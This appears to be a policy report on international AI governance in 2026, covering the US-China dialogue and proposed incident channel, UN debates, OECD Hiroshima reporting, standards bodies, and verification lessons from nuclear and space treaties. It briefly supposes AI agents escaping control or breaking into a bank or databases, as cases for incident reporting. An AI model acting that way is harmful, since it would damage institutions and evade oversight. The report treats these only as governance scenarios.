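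Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the Chinese and American accounts of the May summit used the same phrase to mean different things, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity makes a summit easier to conclude but is dangerous in an alert system. If one government considers an escaped agent a routine software fault, it will not report the escape, and the other government, which considers it an incident, will suspect concealment.

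玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that in November the United States and China would first need to agree on categories and levels of risk. They would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had left these details for November because they lacked time in September.

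US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had similar though looser expectations. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

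### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relays the interview, reports no similar statement from Xi. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them. The phrase is therefore best read as a sign of interest rather than a commitment, especially as it specifies no behaviour that either country must prevent.

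Three days before the meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The leaders met anyway, which suggests that the talks can continue despite this dispute, at least while both governments also want a trade deal. It is less certain that China would share sensitive information about its models under such conditions.

It remains unclear whether officials held the November exchange. The dialogue had met once, in New York, before the presidents formally announced it, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it. BigGo Finance's account doesn't mention a working session on risk levels and reporting deadlines, which would be separate from a conversation between the two leaders. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri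 argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The incident channel, which some commentators compare to the Cold War "red telephone", is so far only a promise. In late September Wang called it a concept, and in November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. Since then there has been no public sign of a contact point, a starting date or a first message.

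According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This promise may prove more useful in a military emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the leaders' personal diplomacy, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

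The American arrangements answer the five questions as follows:

| | Pax Silica | Executive order | US-China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | 24 signatories, without China | Developers that volunteer | Two governments |
| What may it decide? | Joint work on supply chains | Which models are "covered", but not whether a company may release them | Nothing yet; the two sides exchange views and plan to send alerts |
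| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | No developer | Neither country in law |
| How is compliance known? | No check on AI safety; a platform may track shipments | Access for up to 30 days, with no stated test | No check; each side would choose what to report |
| Who pays? | The United States, through the Pax Fund | Presumably the agencies and developers involved | Presumably each government for itself |

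### The Security Council hears the alternatives

Other governments had already shown that they did not want to leave AI governance to the United States and China. France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, convened the meeting at which Kratsios spoke. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

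Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as support for shared global governance. The remarks that Xinhua attributes to Fu include no proposal to limit frontier development. The United States and China therefore disagreed more clearly about who should govern AI than about whether anyone should slow it down.

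Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. This is closer to the American position than to the French one. Because the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto a Security Council resolution, the Council is unlikely to produce binding rules soon.

The outside experts offered more specific ideas. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical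 infrastructure to share warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Bengio's definition and Altman's warning channels would fill the largest gaps in the US-China deal and also include other countries. Licensing would be much harder for the US government to accept, since the June executive order rules it out even within the United States.

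### A first step or a closed club

China says a deal between two powers can lead to wider cooperation. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global governance, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel and called the bilateral talks an important pathway (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation similarly says the UN's processes might eventually bring together the two-power deal and smaller coalitions.

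The practical argument for direct talks is that two governments can agree on a definition faster than 193 can. If they produced a workable list of reportable incidents, other countries could adopt it without starting again. But Kratsios's warning about drift applies directly to these talks, because the United States sees wider governance as the outcome to avoid.

The channel has only two members, and neither government's passage on AI mentions warning anyone else, which suggests that other countries are excluded. Australia would have no right to an alert even if an American AI agent entered another of its databases. So far, the deal has taken nothing away from other countries. It would harm them if Washington and Beijing used it to settle definitions or testing methods privately and then expected everyone else to accept them.

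Middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no leading position in AI, made several proposals in autumn 2026. At a Council meeting, France called for rules and oversight through the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents. In Barbados two months later, Mottley backed liability and emergency cut-offs for foreign developers, and participants asked for shared regional pools of chips.

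These proposals do not yet form a common alternative. Britain could pursue company transparency through its own laws, but France's mechanism needs other states to agree, and a shared pool of chips needs money and suppliers. The European Union's objection to the UN draft in November showed the same lack of unity, since France had asked for UN rules only two months earlier. Governments can support UN governance in principle and still reject a particular text, but their divisions make it easier for the United States and China to proceed without them.

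A real incident would best show whether the deal extends to other countries. Suppose an AI agent built in China or the United States broke into a bank in Kenya. If the two governments warned each other and then Kenya, the channel would already be serving countries outside the deal. The critics would be right if Kenya's government learned of the attack from the bank, days after the United States and China knew about it.

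Other signs could appear sooner. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could publish a definition of an incident and invite other members to use it. They could also share the testing practices that Bessent wants to exchange, so that regulators in other countries could apply them. If they keep the definition secret, or oppose measures in the G20 and the UN that they have accepted between themselves, it will be hard to describe the two-power deal as a first step.

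## Linking the bodies that already exist

Supporters of coordination see AI as many separate problems, most of which already have a specialist body. When a hospital uses AI to read scans, for example, the World Health Organization already knows far more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does about airliners and the IAEA about reactors. Supporters would rather teach these bodies about AI and connect them than build one organisation for everything.

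A new organisation could also take years to set up, because governments must negotiate and then ratify a treaty, and any one of them can block the text if the talks require consensus. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She said of the UN itself, "We would never be able to build this again", according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

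Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) uses case studies of aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial bodies to reach a similar conclusion, that governments should focus more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution to copy. Microsoft sells AI in many countries, so it would gain from compatible rules and might lose from a strong new regulator. The argument is still sound for the uses of AI, but it is weaker for training frontier models, which is not a medical or aviation problem and has no long-established specialist body.

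### What a regime complex is

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies that share a subject, with none above the others. Climate change has one. It includes a UN convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, the World Bank's climate programmes and networks of cities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would get one too, and gave three reasons why it would suit the subject:

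- Governments need progress on several fronts at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and regulating military use, and different bodies can work in parallel.
- Membership can vary with the issue. Some questions need every state, some only a few capable ones, and some need companies at the table.
- Work can start without a treaty, through principles and voluntary norms that organisations later build into their activities.

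The paper also warns that, with nobody in charge, bodies may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps between them. A government that dislikes one body can turn to another or found a rival, which scholars call forum shopping. Cyberspace also has a regime complex, which the paper treats as a warning of how far discord among major powers can fragment one.

The paper said that the search for a single institution had faded within a year of OpenAI's 2023 call for an "IAEA for superintelligence". That judgement has held up poorly, since MIRI has now drafted a treaty and China has founded WAICO. Stewart Patrick, one of the paper's two authors, returned to the subject at an online event in September 2026. The event's announcement, *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026), still gives roles to the UN, large and middle powers, local governments and companies. But it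 leaves open whether the UN "or anybody else" can provide guardrails for AI agents, given the rivalry between the United States and China and between the companies.

The history of other regimes leaves open whether a loose network is better than a central body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compared several regimes and concluded that many of the trade-offs depend on how well governments design the central body. A capable agency with a narrow mandate might be better than a network, but a slow one with a broad mandate would be worse.

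### Three layers

The most detailed recent design comes from ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), its author asks whether "sovereign AI", the drive by states to have their own computing power, models and rules, makes cooperation impossible. He thinks national data centres are mostly harmless to it. The race to train frontier models at home and the spread of conflicting rules do more damage. His answer is to decide, subject by subject, how much agreement the world needs:

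1. A narrow binding core would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems, and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models that took more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones.
2. A layer of voluntary technical cooperation would cover shared test methods, common formats for incident reports, documentation and mutual recognition of assessments. The AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, would host it.
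3. Everything else, including rules on content, data, public purchasing and industrial policy, would stay with national governments.

Stauffacher models his proposal on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments left most banking rules to each country but agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for the few banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system. Regulators identify those banks by their size and by judging how connected and replaceable they are, which is why he pairs compute with demonstrated ability. The comparison makes AI governance look somewhat easier than it is, because most countries already had bank supervisors with legal powers to inspect.

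The binding core has to come with access to AI. Stauffacher expects most states to refuse it if the leaders in AI seem to be stopping others from catching up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on weapons, and many developing countries think the help fell short. He therefore wants early funding for regional computing centres, for open models that any country can build on, such as Switzerland's Apertus, and for adapting open models to local needs. Regional centres would also reduce countries' exposure to other countries' wars. In June 2026, attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

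The core would start at the same threshold as Belfield's agency and so exempt nearly all developers, which should make it easier to accept. But this part of the design does not link existing bodies and would have to be built. Stauffacher wants states to negotiate it in the UN's Global Dialogue, which does not conduct negotiations and whose mandate excludes military AI. He describes no inspectors. The voluntary layer is much closer to what already exists, and he recommends starting on it without waiting for the core.

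### The UN as conductor

At the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker saw the UN's most plausible role as an orchestra conductor's. The UN would use the relationships it already has to coordinate the many existing bodies, and would not produce new frameworks. *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already admitted that so many parallel conversations mean fragmentation.

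Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes something close to a plan, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" in which the UN would connect smaller coalitions, such as countries that pool computing power or that want a common way to detect deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested a modest target for 2027, "minimum viable interoperability", which would consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and test methods in several languages. If Brazil and Kenya recorded incidents in the same format, for example, a Kenyan official could check whether a fault in a widely used model had already appeared in Brazil.

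Chatham House concedes that this approach cannot bind the United States or China, and that a badly run version could fragment governance further. The comparison with an orchestra is also flawed, because musicians have agreed to follow their conductor, but the UN's digital office cannot instruct the G7 or a private standards body. The office would have to offer these bodies something they want, and they are more likely to want a common incident format than another meeting.

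### What companies report to the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process already links several bodies in practice. In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire through which organisations report publicly on how they follow it, and launched it in February 2025. Developers and users of advanced AI may take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has accepted the OECD's AI principles. The questions cover seven areas:

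- finding and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- public documentation of AI systems;
- internal governance and incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content;
- safety research;
- benefits to society.

The first reports were hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 of them in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered a whole company, while others mixed in details of particular models. Few gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned. The questions were part of the problem, because many covered whether an organisation did something but not how it did it.

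The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, separates model developers from those who build or use applications, adds questions about AI agents, and is simpler for small firms. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that 31 organisations did so between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. Of the 31, 26 are from France, Japan, the United States or Canada, and none is from China.

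The new format produces figures that outsiders can use. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, count 26 organisations that build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. A bank choosing a supplier could usefully ask whether the supplier makes that assessment.

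Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. If an organisation's conduct turns out to contradict its report, the OECD may remove it from the public list, so the only penalty is damage to its reputation.

The reports also show how far interoperability has come. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Ségerie and Salter's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and 58% of those (about 46% of all the questions) align strongly or partly. A company can reuse much of its evidence, but a Hiroshima report gives it no legal credit under EU rules.

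Political backing is uneven. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the ministers welcomed the revision, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Technical standards can have more effect than reports because laws can refer to them. Three groups of bodies write the main AI standards.

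The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of about 170 national standards bodies. Its members send experts, many of whom work for companies, to committees that draft standards, collect comments and put the drafts to a vote of the members. ISO works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on standards for AI in general.

The ITU's members are governments, though companies also take part in its study groups. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build on. The standard's supporters are now turning it into a working test system.

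Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act. Their joint AI committee won approval for its first standard in 2026.

None of these texts is binding by itself, but laws can give them legal effect. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes software that screens job applications as high-risk. If a Kenyan company wants to sell such software in the EU and follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. Governments elsewhere can write standards into laws or purchasing contracts, and world trade rules generally require them to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. In the EU, much of this effect will come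 late because legislators have postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months.

The drafting therefore matters a great deal, and China has invested in it. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the work on the ITU's test system, and Chinese experts lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have organised themselves. Yet companies and governments from rival camps can still work together on a narrow technical problem. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments all back an ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents.

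Poorer countries have less influence over standards because committee work takes money and specialists. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends broadening their access so that standards reflect their needs. Even with better access, a benchmark can define how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but someone with political authority still has to decide how much ability is too much.

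### A commission of presidents and executives

In early July 2026 the ITU added another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, chair it, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). Its roughly 44 members include other heads of state, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments are not represented. The commission will meet once a year and issue calls to action on trust in AI, access to it and its use against global problems, but it cannot make rules.

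In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and individuals objected to the membership of the AI for Good Global Commission. They found no meaningful place for civil society or academics, although the ITU has for two decades defended the principle that both belong in internet governance. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people. The Commission's *About the Commission* lists civil society among the groups it brings together, but the named members are overwhelmingly politicians, officials and executives, so the critics have the stronger case.

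The signatories also asked how the commission relates to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The commission says that its work will complement theirs, but that leaves unclear which body a government should approach about which issue. The commission is modelled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. After more than 15 years of that body's advocacy, 2.2 billion people are still offline. Many other factors affect that number, but it does not suggest that calls to action are very effective.

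The designs and mechanisms answer the five questions as follows:

| | Stauffacher's layers | UN as conductor | Hiroshima reports | Technical standards | AI for Good commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | All states, with a technical layer for those willing | Existing bodies and coalitions | Organisations in eligible countries | National standards bodies; in the ITU, governments and companies | About 44 leaders |
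| What may it decide? | Duties for the largest models | Common terms and formats | Nothing; the OECD publishes the answers | How to measure, document or manage AI | Calls to action |
| Whom does it bind? | States, in the core only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to a standard | Nobody |
| How is compliance known? | No stated method for the core | No check | Self-reports, which the OECD checks for completeness | Audits or regulators, where a law requires them | No check |
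| Who pays? | Development banks and donors, for access | Presumably the UN and donors | Presumably the OECD, and each organisation for its own report | Members' fees, sales of standards and the experts' employers | Presumably the ITU and its partners |

### What holds and what falls through

Defenders of a regime complex can argue that it survives the exit of any one power. If the United States left an inspection agency, the agency would lose access to most of the data centres worth inspecting, whereas in a network the other bodies would carry on. There is some evidence for this, since the US government rejects global governance of AI, yet six of the 31 organisations that completed the new Hiroshima questionnaire are American, including the developers of two of the strongest models. But this arrangement involves only a yearly questionnaire, and nobody knows whether they would stay in one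 that could delay a release.

Forum shopping is already visible. China has a strong position in the ITU and still founded WAICO, which is also meant to harmonise technical standards. A government that loses an argument in one body could try the other. Companies can similarly point to a voluntary report when a customer asks about a stricter code. But being able to choose a forum also lets a few countries adopt a tougher standard together when a universal body will not.

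The gap on catastrophic risk is more serious. The OECD publishes what companies tell it, standards bodies define measurements, and the AI safety institutes test models largely by agreement with the developers. None of them could stop a dangerous training run, and linking them better would not give them that power. Stauffacher acknowledges this by including a binding core in his design. The Carnegie paper also lists collective security among the functions a complete regime complex must perform.

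Overlap also strains small governments. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI summit and a UN forum on the information society. All three were in session on the 7th, so a ministry with two officials working on AI could not have sent one to each that day. A week after they ended, China opened its own conference in Shanghai. Chatham House suggests holding the UN's dialogue work alongside the ITU's events, which would save air fares but not add staff. Stauffacher proposes funding lasting representation in Geneva for developing countries. Common incident formats and mutual recognition would reduce officials' work at home, whichever meetings they had to miss.

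## Can compliance be checked? Lessons from nuclear and space law

Common formats and voluntary reports depend on the honesty of the people who fill them in. A limit on frontier AI would need outside checks, and critics doubt that these could work, because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and armies. Governments have faced this difficulty before with nuclear and space technology. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and a rocket that launches weather satellites can carry a warhead.

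### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed handing the dangerous parts of the technology to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that could produce bomb material, because the experts thought inspections alone could not stop a determined government. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His version guaranteed that violators would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

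Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss checks. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that on 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

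The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium resources at the start, and the United States would give up its bombs at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The United States had its own worry, because it was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides, since one thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival.

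Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin's papers show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, so he accepted inspection in principle. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

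The two governments never tried any checks, so the failure is little evidence of whether checks can work. It is better evidence that a lagging country will not open its laboratories to a rival before the rival gives up its lead. China could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that began with a survey of its data centres while American export controls stayed in place.

### The non-proliferation bargain

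The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. It let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, but obliged them to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a count that still includes North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined.

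*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the NPT's relative success to its timing. By the late 1960s the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both gained from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

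In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but so are the American and Soviet alliances, which gave many countries protection without a bomb of their own.

The disarmament half of the bargain has gone much worse. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference, held about every five years, ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. An AI treaty that let the leading states keep their most capable models would create the same grievance, and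 probably sooner, because AI is worth far more to an ordinary economy than nuclear technology.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA checks the promise not to build weapons in five steps:

1. Declaration. The government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant works.
2. Material accounting. Operators record every delivery, shipment and loss, much as a bank records money. At intervals they measure what is actually there, and inspectors compare the result with the books. Small differences are normal, because some material sticks to pipes, but a large one needs an explanation.
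3. Seals and cameras. Between visits, inspectors leave seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that nobody can move material without leaving a trace.
4. Inspection. Inspectors count items, weigh them, take samples and check the seals. They come more often where a state could turn its material into a weapon quickly. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's guidelines call for a check every month.
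5. Report. The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. If its 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states (IAEA, 2025). But it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states, or 39% of the 190. For most of the others, it could confirm that the material the government had declared was in peaceful use, but could not rule out a hidden programme.

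### What inspectors found and missed

Iraq exposed this weakness. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material during the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. Their routine inspections had not included the buildings where this work was done.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in response. A state that accepts it must declare more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium long after the material is gone. By 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards. It is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear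 work can decline it.

South Africa is the clearest success. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then used its production records to check that it had declared all its nuclear material. They could do this because the government wanted the world to believe its declaration.

In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration, but other governments failed to stop the nuclear programme. The country admitted inspectors in 1992, and their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused them access to two waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It withdrew from the treaty the following month and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The NPT allows any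 member to leave with three months' notice, so a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

An accurate inspection report can also fail to stop the accusing states from using force. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and they found no evidence of such a programme either.

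Iran is the current test of whether compliance can be checked. The IAEA stopped its verification work there when Israel began its attacks in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In November 2026 the four Western powers on the agency's board complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They say no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also fears that confidential information will leak, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for details of its programme. The agency does not know the exact location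 of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

Inspection reports do help an enemy choose targets, though Iran's fear of this may be partly an excuse. This matters for MIRI's draft treaty, which would allow attacks on dangerous AI projects as a last resort. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips, but the Iranian case suggests it could also end inspections of whatever survived.

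### Limits on what the other side could see

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found it easiest to agree on limits that each could check from outside. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where instruments abroad could detect an explosion. They left out underground tests because inspectors might have to visit a site to tell a small test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets offered three. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellite photographs, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

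Inspections came later, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy a total of 2,692 missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

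The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of not checking compliance. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. A limit on AI training would therefore need inspectors on site or monitoring equipment inside the data centre, so verifying it would be more like verifying the missile treaty of 1987 than the test ban of 1963.

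The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on communication than on arms limits. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which they first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. In 1971, eight years after the hotline agreement, they also promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has no published rule about what to report. But a hotline needs no inspectors, since each side has its own reason to get the message through.

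### Space law

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the best precedent for acting early. When governments signed it, nobody had put a weapon in orbit or landed a person on the Moon. The treaty forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and territorial claims on the Moon. Just under 120 states are parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

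The superpowers gave up little by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because a bomb there would have been harder to control and aim than a missile in a silo. The ban also spared both of them the expense of a new arms race. It does not cover conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space.

The Outer Space Treaty provides for very little checking. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied that it planned to put one in orbit, and two months later it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the treaty's ban on doing so. No state has publicly proved a violation of the ban in nearly sixty years. This is only weak evidence that a rule can work without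 checks, because for most of that time nobody had much reason to break it.

Talks failed where space technology had more military value. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because many systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. This problem is worse with AI. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an attacker exploit them.

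Space law has been more useful after an accident. States are responsible for what their private companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the convention, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. It remains the only claim of its kind that states have settled. Barbados's demand that foreign developers pay for damage caused by their AI agents follows similar logic. But Canada could identify the satellite from its wreckage, and an AI agent that has broken into a bank may be much harder to trace.

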